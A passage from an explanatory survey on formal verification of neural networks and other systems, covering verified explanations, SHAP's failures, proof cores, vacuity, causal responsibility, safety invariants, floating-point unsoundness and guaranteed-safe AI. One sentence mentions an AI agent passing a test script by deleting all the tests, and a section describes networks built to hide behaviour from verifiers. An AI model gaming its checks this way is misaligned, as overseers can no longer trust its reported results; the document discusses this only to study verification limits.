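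*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) tests the largest network in this line of work, which has about 230,000 neurons with activation functions and 17 million parameters. The standard method took about seven hours for each colour photograph from CIFAR-10. It kept 731 of the 1,024 pixels on average but could not show that any of them was necessary, because it also keeps a pixel whenever the verifier runs out of time. The paper's new method labels such pixels "unknown" and lets them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. It took less than two hours and kept 733 pixels, with counterexamples for 467 of them.

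Another approach is to choose a model that is easier to explain. A neural additive model uses a separate small network to score each feature, then adds up the scores. Suppose an approved applicant is 6 points above the pass mark, and changes to four features could lower her score by up to 5, 4, 3 and 2 points. An algorithm that frees the 5-point feature first can't free any others, so it keeps three. If it frees the 2-point and 3-point features first, it keeps only two. Both results are minimal, because none of the kept features can also be freed, but only the second has the fewest features possible. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a verifier to rank features by how much they could lower the score, and obtain explanations with about four to six features.

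| Source | Data | Average number of features kept | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (2022) | MNIST, changes up to 5% | 181 pixels | 3 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues (2024) | MNIST, changes up to 5% | 101 pixels | 42 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues (2024) | GTSRB, changes up to 1% | 356 pixels | 4 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST, changes up to 25% | 457 pixels | 74 minutes |
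| De Palma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, changes up to 6% | 733 pixels | 109 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues (2026) | CREDIT, a financial dataset | 3.8 features | 2 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues (2026) | FICO HELOC, home-equity credit | 5.6 features | 5 minutes |

The networks, computers and permitted changes differ, so the rows give only a rough idea of progress. Each average from De Palma and colleagues is based on three images.

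*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports much faster results but proves something different. A user names a dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. The tool ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for the wrong sign, then proves that small changes to the top-ranked pixels cannot raise that score above the correct sign's. On traffic signs this took 47 seconds and yielded 31 pixels on average. Because the proof varies these pixels, it does not show that they are sufficient for the decision. The basic guarantee also does not rule out a switch to a third sign. The tool looks for the longest run of top-ranked pixels that passes the test, and this run would be longer for a more robust network, so a smaller set is not necessarily better.

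### Scores that point to the wrong feature

Marques-Silva argues that explanations without such guarantees can seriously mislead people. The main example is SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods. SHAP takes the difference between a model's output and its average output, and divides it among the features with a formula from game theory.

Consider a model with three features, where x₁ and x₂ can be 0 or 1 and x₃ can be 0, 1 or 2.

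- If x₁ = 1, the output is 1/2.
- If x₁ = 0 and x₃ is 0 or 2, the output is 0.
- If x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the output is 9/2 when x₂ = 0 and 9/4 when x₂ = 1.

For the input (1, 1, 2), the output is 1/2. The value of x₁ alone guarantees this output, so {x₁} is the only abductive explanation. It is also the only contrastive explanation, because changing x₂ or x₃ has no effect while x₁ is 1.

To calculate the SHAP scores, we reveal the three values one at a time. After each step, we average the output over all inputs that agree with the values revealed so far.

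| Values revealed | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 13/16 |
| x₂ = 1 | 5/8 |
| x₃ = 2 | 1/4 |
| x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 2 | 1/4 |
| x₁ = 1, with or without the others | 1/2 |

A feature's SHAP score is how much revealing its value changes the average output, averaged over all six possible orders. In two of the orders x₁ comes first, and revealing it lowers the average output by 5/16. In one order it comes after x₂ but before x₃, and revealing it lowers the average output by 1/8. In the other three it comes after x₃, and revealing it raises the average output by 1/4. The total is −10/16 − 2/16 + 12/16 = 0, so x₁ gets a score of zero even though it is the only feature that matters. The other two features, x₂ and x₃, get scores of −1/16 and −1/4.

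A defender of SHAP could reply that the scores correctly measure something else, which is how learning a feature's value changes the expected output. For example, someone who knew none of the values would rightly expect a lower output on learning that x₃ is 2, because that rules out the highest outputs. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a person who wants to change the result, or to find out whether an error on file affected it, would be looking at the wrong feature.

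Simple models can mislead in a similar way. A lender could write the guarantor rule as a decision tree that checks for past defaults first, then income, then a guarantor. The refused applicant's path through the tree would be "no past default, low income, no guarantor", even though the absence of a past default made no difference to the refusal. Marques-Silva reports that such paths can contain any number of redundant features.

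Sampling introduces another kind of error. Anchors, a popular method, searches for a set of features that almost always forces the output, and tests candidates on randomly altered inputs. Bassan and colleagues (2025) found that its explanations were sufficient, meaning that they always forced the output, for only 25% of MNIST images and 3% of CIFAR-10 images. This test is stricter than the method's own standard, which requires only a high probability, so a set that works for 99% of altered images fails. The evidence from additive models is stronger. People usually interpret these models by plotting each feature's curve from sample points. When Bassan and colleagues (2026) replaced their verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced points per curve, only 31% of the resulting explanations for CREDIT and 25% of those for FICO HELOC were sufficient, because the samples missed dips in the curves.

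### Explanations too large to read

A list of 733 pixels out of 1,024 is hardly an explanation. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that standard explanations can be too large to be meaningful, and suggest looking first at the pixels with counterexamples. In one of their MNIST images, these pixels show a recognisable change in the digit. Most papers in this area judge explanations by their size and how quickly they can be computed, and Wu and colleagues (2024) leave the question of whether explanations are useful to people for future work.

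One remedy is to accept a probabilistic explanation, which is a set of features that makes the output very likely instead of certain. In the loan example, if all combinations of the other features are equally common, an applicant without a guarantor is refused in three cases out of four, so {no guarantor} is an explanation at the 75% level. This explanation is shorter, but the applicant no longer learns that a higher income would have got her the loan. The percentage also depends on how common each combination is, which the lender has to estimate.

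Another variant, the inflated explanation, keeps the guarantee but replaces exact values with ranges. For the applicant who scored 564 under the lender's formula, the abductive explanation is {income of €32,000, one missed payment}. It omits debt because clearing her debts would not have been enough to pass, although one of the two American methods for choosing reasons would have named debt. The inflated version is that the lender refuses anyone with an income below €35,000 and at least one missed payment, whatever their debts. This rule is easy to read, covers many other applicants and shows her how far her income is from the point where debt starts to matter.

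### Several explanations for one refusal

Suppose another applicant has a low income, a past default and no guarantor. There are two abductive explanations, {low income, no guarantor} and {past default, no guarantor}. The algorithm returns only one, depending on the order in which it tests the features. If it tests the past default first, it frees that feature and returns {low income, no guarantor}.

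That explanation is correct, but it could lead the applicant to expect approval once her income rises, when the lender would refuse her again because of the default. If the default belonged to someone else, she would have no reason to look for the mistake. A lender that didn't want to discuss its default records could choose the order to keep them out of its explanations.

The obvious response is to list every explanation, which programs can do by using the relation between the two kinds. They choose a minimal set of features that includes at least one from each contrastive explanation found so far, then test whether that set forces the output. If it does, the set is an abductive explanation. If it doesn't, the counterexample leads to a new contrastive one. For this applicant the contrastive explanations are {guarantor} and {income, past default}, which show that a higher income alone won't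 be enough. A shorter summary would list the features that appear in at least one abductive explanation, here all three, and those that appear in every one, here only the guarantor.

Listing every valid explanation is practical when a decision depends on a handful of features, but not for images. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) report hundreds to thousands of valid explanations for a single image, even though their explanations consist of concepts such as "harbour" instead of pixels. They therefore count how often each explanation recurs across many images that the network classifies in the same way, such as all the trucks it misclassifies as cars. A few short explanations cover most of the images in a group. This may help an engineer, but someone who wants to know about one image still has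 to choose among its explanations.

### Applicants who could not exist

An abductive explanation must hold for every combination of values, including impossible ones. Suppose only employers act as guarantors, and only for staff on high incomes. Then nobody has both a low income and a guarantor, so a low income alone ensures refusal for any real applicant. The standard definition still requires the explanation to include "no guarantor", to exclude a combination that never occurs.

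Researchers have responded by inferring constraints on the inputs and requiring the guarantee to hold only for inputs that satisfy them. This can shorten explanations, as it does here. But if the constraints come from past data, an unusual applicant may violate them, and then the theorem will not cover her.

VeriX's limit on changes to each pixel also excludes many unrealistic inputs, but the limit is hard to choose. For one handwritten "0", Wu and colleagues (2022) found that no change of up to 1% per pixel could alter the network's answer, so the algorithm freed every pixel and the explanation was empty. With larger limits, more pixels had to stay fixed. Wu and colleagues colour each pixel by the largest limit at which it can be freed, to show users how the explanation depends on the limit. A narrow limit would be less suitable for a loan decision, because an applicant may want to know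 about changes much larger than 5%.

### Different mechanisms, same explanation

Abductive and contrastive explanations depend only on which outputs go with which inputs, so two models that always agree on their outputs have the same explanations, however differently they work inside. In the XOR network from earlier, x₂ alone determines the output, so {x₂} is the explanation whether the network copies x₂ or compares it with x₁ and then undoes the comparison. This hardly matters to the refused borrower, who wants to know which facts about her led to the refusal, but it matters more to someone who needs to know why the model relies on those facts.

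Canizales and colleagues explain an image classifier's decisions using some of its internal activations. They divide the classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of activations, and a head, which turns the activations into an answer. For each of 150 to 300 concepts, they use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to find a direction in the activations. They can then erase a concept by removing the activations' component in that direction. An abductive explanation is then a minimal set of concepts that, when kept, preserves the answer whichever other concepts they erase. For some correctly classified photographs of ships, the set contained only "harbour", which suggests that the network can recognise a ship by its surroundings.

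The guarantee is weaker for concepts than for input features. With 300 concepts, nobody could test every combination of erasures, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the head away from its original answer. If so, one run with all the other concepts erased is enough. Their experiments support the assumption but do not prove it. Erasing one concept can also disturb others, and a direction labelled "harbour" may respond to something else, such as open water. Even without these problems, the explanation would show which concepts the head needs but not how the encoder detects them.

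## What can engineers learn from a proof?

An engineer who maintains a system usually wants to know which part is responsible for a behaviour, which parts can be changed without checking everything again, and what would make the system stop meeting its specification. The engineer can't answer these questions just from knowing that a property was proved, but the proof often contains information that helps. Researchers in formal verification have worked on extracting this information since the 1990s.

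### Failures teach more than successes

When a specification fails, an engineer can run the counterexample, watch what goes wrong and trace the fault. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) counts one bad scenario as good evidence that a system is unsafe, but no finite number of good scenarios could show that a car or an aircraft is safe in the infinitely many situations that nobody tested.

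A long counterexample may itself need explaining. In hardware verification, a counterexample is a trace that lists the value of each signal at each clock cycle. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a tool in IBM's RuleBase verification platform that puts red dots on the values that caused the failure. Suppose the specification requires a grant in the cycle after each request, and a 100-cycle trace has a request in cycle 40 but no grant in cycle 41. The dots would mark those two values, and the engineer could ignore the rest. Computing the causes exactly would be too slow for interactive use, so the tool approximates them in a single pass over the trace.

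When verification succeeds, the engineer has no counterexample trace to examine or run. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, observe that most model checkers (verifiers that explore a system's possible states) give the user no further information after a positive answer. A certificate makes that answer more trustworthy, but Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, argue that both certificates and counterexamples show *that* a system meets or fails its specification while giving only a rudimentary understanding of why.

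### Which parts did the proof use?

A proof by contradiction rarely needs every constraint that the verifier starts with. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the constraints that already contradict one another. It is minimal if dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. For the three-neuron network from earlier and the claim that y is greater than −1, one minimal core has four members:

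y = f₂ + 2f₃, f₂ ≥ 0, f₃ ≥ 0, y ≤ −1.

Like the simpler certificate, it leaves out the earlier layers, so an engineer can retrain them without checking this property again. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses minimal cores in a similar way when someone compresses a network, for example by rounding its weights. The core from the original proof guides the verification of the compressed version, so it doesn't have to start from scratch. The idea is new for networks, and Isac and colleagues believed they were the first to study such dependencies in them, although *MUC-G4* had appeared some months before.

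Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, extended cores to systems that run step by step. Their example is a small filter whose output y starts from 0. On each step, the filter does three things:

- It combines a new input x with the previous output, using some function f, to get a.
- It takes the absolute value, b = |a|.
- It adds b to the previous output to get the new y.

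The property is that y is never negative. Since b is never negative, adding it to a non-negative previous output gives another non-negative output. This argument uses the second and third equations, which form an inductive validity core, but not the first. The engineer can therefore replace f with any other function, even a neural network, and the property will still hold. An ordinary dependency analysis would have missed this because it traces everything that feeds into y, including f.

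The simplest way to find such a core is to delete one equation at a time and rerun the verifier, much as the algorithm for abductive explanations frees one feature at a time. Ghassabani and colleagues' faster method starts from the finished proof. It identifies the lemmas the proof needed, then uses the solver to find an unsatisfiable core of what remains. On 476 models with proved properties, it added an average of 17% to the verification time with the solver Z3. The cores were about 21% larger than minimal ones, but guaranteeing minimality added roughly 3,200% to the time.

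Even a minimal core may be only one of several. Suppose a system has two switches, both on at the start, and a separate rule keeps each of them on. The property is that at least one switch is on. Either rule alone is enough to prove this, so each rule is a minimal core by itself. An engineer can safely change the rule that one core leaves out, but changing both rules could turn off both switches and break the property.

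Ghassabani and colleagues also asked what the most general system that still has the property would be. It can start in any state with the property and move to any other state with it. They call this answer disappointing because it has no connection with the system the engineer built. Cores are useful because they refer to parts of the actual design. Certification standards for safety-critical systems usually require a table that links each requirement to the parts that implement it. Engineers often compile this table by hand, but a core can supply the entries for a proved requirement automatically.

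### Properties that hold for an empty reason

The specification "every request is eventually granted" is true of a system that never sends a request. Verification researchers call such a result vacuous. Chockler reports that researchers at IBM typically found 20% of specifications passing vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the environment.

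*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) checks for a vacuous result by replacing the specification with the claim that its precondition never occurs. If the system satisfies "there is never a request", the original result was vacuous. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi gave a more general test, which replaces one part of the specification with the value that makes the specification hardest to satisfy, then checks whether it still holds. In the example, replacing "granted" with "false" again gives the claim that no request occurs.

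A typing error could cause the same problem for a neural network. If someone swapped the upper and lower limits of one input range in an ACAS Xu specification, no encounter would fall within the range. Every network would then satisfy the specification, and a proof checker would rightly accept the certificate. A minimal core could expose the mistake, because it might contain the two contradictory limits and nothing from the network.

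Commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuity. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that no equivalent check exists for the test suites and scripts that most developers use to decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. For instance, a script that reports success when no test has failed would also report success if the agent had deleted all the tests.

### Used parts and causes

Cores show which parts a proof used, but those parts are not necessarily the causes of the result. Baier and colleagues connect this with coverage, a counterpart to vacuity in which engineers change the system instead of the specification. A part is covered if changing it alone would make the specification false, and a proof can use parts that are not covered.

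Sometimes the proof includes an unnecessary step. For example, the trimmed certificate for the three-neuron network relied on the input range, which a minimal core would have left out.

Backups are harder to deal with. In an example from Chockler, one request is followed by three grants, and the specification requires at least one. A proof needs only the first grant, which then forms a minimal core by itself. But without the first grant, the second would still have satisfied the specification. The other two grants are just as dispensable, so none of the three is a cause if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened.

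Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation, which Baier and colleagues summarise, avoids this conclusion. It requires that the cause and the effect both occurred and that the cause contains nothing superfluous. The effect must also disappear without the cause under some contingency, which is a change elsewhere that leaves the effect in place. Removing the second and third grants is such a contingency, because the request still gets its grant, but now only because of the first. Each grant therefore counts as a cause.

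Chockler and Halpern measure how much each cause matters by its degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that cause. Each of the three grants has a responsibility of 1/3. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

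A part with a responsibility of 1 is a single point of failure. Chockler and colleagues suggest that a responsibility of 1/100 may indicate more redundancy than the system needs. Computing exact values is feasible only for very small systems, so practical tools look only for the most influential causes. The results also depend on how engineers model the system. A model that records the order of the grants can make the first grant the only cause.

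All of this concerns why a property holds, which may explain little of what the system does. The absolute value in the filter explains why y is never negative, but not why y went from 3 to 10 on a particular step, which depends on f and the input. The proof would still hold if the engineer replaced f, yet f may be the function that matters most to users.

### A car that can always stop

Some proofs give the same reason that an engineer would give. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and its brakes reduce its speed by b each second. Stopping takes a distance of v²/2b, so the car can stop in time as long as

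v² ≤ 2bd.

Braking preserves this condition. The speed falls at rate b and the distance at rate v, so the two sides change as follows:

- v² changes at the rate 2v × (−b) = −2bv.
- 2bd changes at the rate 2b × (−v) = −2bv.

The gap between the two sides therefore stays the same until the car stops, so if the condition holds when braking begins, it holds throughout. Because v² cannot be negative, d cannot become negative either, and the car never passes the obstacle.

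With b = 5 m/s² and d = 40 m, the right side is 2 × 5 × 40 = 400, so the car may travel at up to 20 m/s. If it brakes from 20 m/s, after two seconds it is moving at 10 m/s with 10 m left, and both sides equal 100. After four seconds it stops at the obstacle. At 22 m/s it would need 48.4 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

To use the condition as an invariant, a prover must also show that every round of the control program preserves it and that it implies the safety requirement, as Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues explain in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022). The calculation above covers only rounds in which the car brakes. In the other rounds, the controller must leave enough room for the delay before its next decision. The controller in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022)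 does this by comparing the distance to the obstacle with the minimum safe distance for one more cycle.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and has a controller that updates every half second. By the next update, the car could have reached 11 m/s and travelled 5.25 m. It would then need another 12.1 m to stop. The controller may therefore allow full acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 17.35 m away, although the car could stop from its present speed in 10 m.

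An engineer can answer all three questions from this proof. The brakes and the distance check are responsible for safety. The rest of the driving software can change freely, and Selvaraj and colleagues treat it as a black box whose requests the safety controller overrides when necessary. The result no longer holds if the invariant fails, because a car with v² greater than 2bd will hit the obstacle even at full braking. If a wet road reduced b to 4 m/s², the speed limit at 40 m would fall from 20 m/s to about 17.9 m/s.

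The complete formal proof is much less readable than the invariant. Mitsch argues in *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems* that invariants can explain why such systems are safe, but concedes that proof terms, the most detailed records that the prover KeYmaera X produces, are hard to decipher and mainly useful for checking. The invariant is readable largely because a person chose it. Platzer sees it as an advantage that designers can supply the critical invariants themselves when automatic search fails.

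An invariant that a program finds may be less helpful. *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (2019) compares two cars with different constant accelerations and proves that the one with the greater acceleration is faster after covering the same distance. Write a₁ and a₂ for the accelerations, v₁ and v₂ for the current speeds, and u₁ and u₂ for the starting speeds. A search over polynomials produced the invariant

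a₁(v₂² − u₂²) − a₂(v₁² − u₁²) = 0.

The researchers wrote that they had no "intuitive explanation for this invariant", but there is one close to the braking argument. A car's squared speed grows by twice its acceleration times the distance covered. After a distance s, both terms in the invariant therefore equal 2a₁a₂s, so they cancel. The proof was correct before anyone gave this explanation, and checking the proof would not have produced it.

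A readable invariant can also be part of a bad proof. Selvaraj and colleagues show how careless assumptions could let someone prove a faulty driving controller safe. A model can reasonably assume that no obstacle appears too close for the car to stop. But if it applies this assumption on every cycle, obstacles in effect move out of the way of a car that never brakes. In another faulty model, the assumptions restrict the car so much that the controller never has to do anything. An engineer who reads only the invariant would not notice either error. Selvaraj and colleagues prove conditions, relating the invariant to the assumptions, that rule out both.

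### Proofs about learned networks

A trained network does not come with an invariant that somebody chose for a reason, and researchers can even train the invariant itself. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes certificates that are themselves neural networks. A program trains the certificate on sample states of the system, and a solver then checks that it meets the required conditions in every state. This can prove that a machine is safe when nobody can find a formula like v² ≤ 2bd, but it leaves the engineer with a second network to understand.

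In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023) made what they believed was the first attempt to interpret proofs about networks. The proofs show that small changes to an image's pixels cannot change a classifier's answer. The verifier computes a range of possible values for each neuron in the second-to-last layer, and Banerjee and colleagues call each range a proof feature. The last layer combines these neurons into a score for each class. A feature's priority is the most that its neuron could add to or subtract from the correct class's lead.

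Suppose the lead over a rival class is 2n₁ − n₂ + 0.1n₃, where n₁ lies between 3 and 4, n₂ between 0 and 1, and n₃ between 0 and 2. The lead is at least 6 − 1 + 0 = 5, so the classification is safe. The priorities are 8, 1 and 0.2. The method keeps the features with the highest priorities, disconnects the other neurons and runs the verifier again. With n₁ alone, the lead is at least 6, so this feature is sufficient. In a large layer, the method tests half of the remaining features at a time, so it needs far fewer verifier runs.

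Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) published a revised version with a stronger verifier and the following results for very small pixel changes.

| Training method | MNIST: neurons in the layer | MNIST: average features kept | CIFAR-10: neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10: average features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 2.0 | 100 | 11.1 |
| Adversarial (on images altered to fool the network) | 1,000 | 6.0 | 100 | 9.7 |
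| Certified (on a verifier's worst-case estimate) | 100 | 6.2 | 256 | 5.3 |
| Combined | 100 | 3.5 | 250 | 9.0 |

These sets are small enough to examine one feature at a time. Banerjee and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the top feature in each proof. With standard training, the feature responded to parts of the object but also to the background, which they regard as spurious. Adversarial training removed some of the response to the background. Certified training removed most of it, along with some of the response to the object, and the combined method fell in between. So proofs of the same property for two networks can depend on different parts of the image.

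This result rests on pictures that the researchers judged by eye, and the VeriX experiments showed that background pixels are not always spurious. The features also belong to a particular verifier's proof, although the top feature was the same for different verifiers in more than 95% of cases. Two networks with identical outputs can also have different features.

Another problem is that the extracted set identifies what supports the classification but can omit what threatens it, so an engineer may not learn from it what could break the result. In the example, disconnecting n₂ raised the minimum lead from 5 to 6, because n₂ counts against the correct class. The real network still contains n₂, and the proof about that network needs an upper limit on n₂'s value. The extracted set leaves out this limit, so it is not a core of the original proof.

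The circuits that Hadad and colleagues later certified are better in this respect. They must stay close to the full network's outputs, so they cannot gain much by dropping the neurons that count against an answer. Isac and colleagues have worked on shrinking the proof itself by tracing which lemmas it depends on. Neither line of work explains what a neuron or a lemma means, so engineers still need interpretability methods for that.

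A well-chosen invariant comes closest to answering everything an engineer asks, while the other techniques each answer part of it:

| Technique | Which part is responsible? | What may be changed safely? | What would break the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample with causes marked | The values behind one failure | No answer | One case that already fails |
| Minimal core | One set of parts sufficient for the proof | Anything outside the core, while the core stays fixed | Only candidates, since there may be backups |
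| Vacuity check | Whether part of the specification had no effect | No answer | No answer, but a warning that the result may be empty |
| Coverage and responsibility | The causes of the property, ranked by influence | Any single part with a responsibility below 1 | Any part with a responsibility of 1 |
| Braking invariant | The brakes and the distance check | Any software that the safety controller can override | Any state in which v² exceeds 2bd |
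| Proof features | The neurons that most support the classification | No answer | No answer, since threatening neurons may be missing |

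## Does a proof about an abstract model explain the deployed system?

A proof that a car will brake safely is about a set of equations, which may not describe the car accurately on a wet road. Every safety proof is about a mathematical object, which can differ from the system in use in three ways. Engineers may have simplified the network to make the proof possible. The proof may use exact numbers, while the computer rounds them. And a proof about effects on the world, such as whether a car hits something, needs a model of the world, which may be wrong.

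### Proofs over a smaller network

Verifiers often save time by working on a smaller version of a network. Bassan and colleagues did this when they merged similar neurons to speed up their explanations of a traffic-sign classifier. A user who has a certificate for the smaller network still needs to know that the result holds for the original.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed a certificate that covers both points. If f is the original network and f̂ the smaller one, the argument runs:

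- f̂ has no counterexample.
- If f̂ has no counterexample, then f has none.
- Therefore f has no counterexample.

The proof-producing verifier Marabou can supply a certificate for the first line. The second line requires a proof that f̂ is an over-approximation of f, which was the new part. To merge a group of neurons with similar output ranges, the method deletes them and calculates the lowest and highest totals they could have sent to each neuron in the next layer. The smaller network adds this range where the original adds a single number. Its output for each input is therefore a range that always includes the original's output. A checker can confirm the construction layer by layer in exact arithmetic, without deciding which neurons to merge.

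Like Bassan and colleagues' method, the algorithm tests counterexamples on the original network and refines the smaller network when necessary. It generates the two proofs only after an ordinary verifier has reported success. Elboher and colleagues expected these certificates to be much shorter than those for full networks, but they presented the paper as work in progress and left implementation and measurements for later.

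### What merging loses

A network with two neurons shows how safety can carry over while the mechanism disappears. It computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Until x reaches 1, the second neuron is inactive and y equals x. After that, both neurons' outputs rise at the same rate, so y stays at x − (x − 1) = 1.

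Suppose a verifier merges both neurons. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The smaller network is just this interval, which doesn't depend on the input x.

The interval is enough to prove that y is always greater than −1.5, but not that y is at least −0.5. The second bound also holds, but the interval allows y = −1. For y to be −1, the first neuron would have to be 0, which requires x = 0, while the second was 1, which requires x = 2. Restoring only one neuron doesn't rule this value out. The smaller network still allows it at x = 0 if the first neuron is restored, and at x = 2 if the second is.

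The interval argument explains why y stays above −1.5. The first neuron never contributes less than 0 and the second never subtracts more than 1, so nothing else about the network matters for this bound, which would hold even if the two neurons received different inputs. But the interval cannot explain why y levels off at 1, because that depends on the two neurons rising together.

A proof of a stronger property can still leave out the mechanism. A verifier could split the inputs at x = 1 and calculate intervals for each half, which would put y between 0 and 1 on the lower half and between 0 and 2 on the upper half. These bounds prove that y is at least −0.5, but they do not show that y is constant on the upper half. To prove that y never exceeds 1, the verifier would have to use the cancellation.

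Another approach is to use a simplified model that is slightly wrong, prove a limit on its error, and tighten the specification by that amount. Abate describes this technique for models of physical systems. In the two-neuron example, the formula x/2 could replace the network, since it never differs from y by more than 0.5. To show that y is at least −0.5, we then only need to prove that x/2 is at least 0, which is obvious. The formula is easier to read than the network and correctly suggests that larger inputs tend to give larger outputs, but it is misleading for inputs between 1 and 2, where y does not change. Abate notes that for realistic systems, programs either take a long time to find a small abstract model or quickly produce a very large one.

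### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Even a proof about the full network usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the running program rounds, so the order of operations can change the answer. In double precision, a common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In a deployed network, the order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. It can also vary at random when a processor does many additions in parallel.

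In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier can be practically unsound, even for a function that only adds up its inputs.

They then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on networks they had altered to behave differently in different computing environments. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four networks it was tested on. One network classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 98% on the same graphics processor when the batch size increased from 1 image to 10.

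Szász and colleagues designed these networks to fool verifiers. In an ordinary network, rounding usually shifts the scores only slightly, so the answer is likely to change only for inputs near the boundary between two classes. The result is most worrying when the network's supplier has a reason to cheat, as a developer seeking a regulator's approval might.

Using an abstract model limits what a proof can explain. Suppose an inspector wants to know why a neural network fails on a 32-bit machine, and the cause is rounding. In a model that uses exact arithmetic, nothing is rounded and the order of additions makes no difference. A proof about that model could be correct and still leave out the cause of the failure.

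Using exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the deployed network still rounds. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the computing environment. If the environment always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can use the same order, precision and rounding rules, and its bounds will hold for the deployed network. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit.

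### A model of the world

Most proofs about networks relate inputs to outputs, such as an image to a label. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to prove claims about outcomes, such as whether an AI system's actions injure anyone. They therefore add a world model to the usual specification and verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier may prove only an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

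For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the rest of the car, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The specification would be a set of driving rules in order of priority. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks low. A model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and one proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics ranks higher still.

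The AI system can remain a black box, because the guarantee concerns what it does. People do have to trust the world model, so it should ideally be understandable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model may be easier to understand than the AI system, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. A proof that a chess move cannot lead to checkmate within three turns shows why the move is safe, but it need not refer to how the program chose the move.

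### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing tool Hypothesis, criticised these proposals in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He wants formal verification to be part of a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verifiers can usefully handle. He also considers conclusions irrelevant if they rest on treating floating-point numbers as real numbers. That is too strong for an ordinary network in a controlled environment, but the tests by Szász and colleagues show that the concern is legitimate.

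He mainly objects that the guaranteed safe approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend that effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection, that the world may be too complex to model, and gave three replies. Their first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a system provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model, it will meet it in reality with probability at least

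(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in 100,000, the formula guarantees only a 70% chance of a safe hour. If ε is one in ten million, the guarantee rises to 99.6%. The reply is mathematically sound, but the guarantee depends almost entirely on ε, which the proof cannot supply and somebody has to estimate from observations of the world.

Their second reply is that an AI system could pose a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the system's knowledge might be in a form that nobody can read or check. Also, a plan can succeed if the planner understands one route to its goal, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route.

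The last reply is the strongest. Any strategy for making AI safe, including threat modelling, relies on assumptions about the world. A world model makes these assumptions explicit, so critics can challenge them more easily, but they may still be false. Mitsch, who supports using formal models as explanations, accepts that there is always a gap between even the most detailed model and the real system. Engineers can derive a program from its design and prove each step, but they cannot do the same for the physical world because they did not design it.

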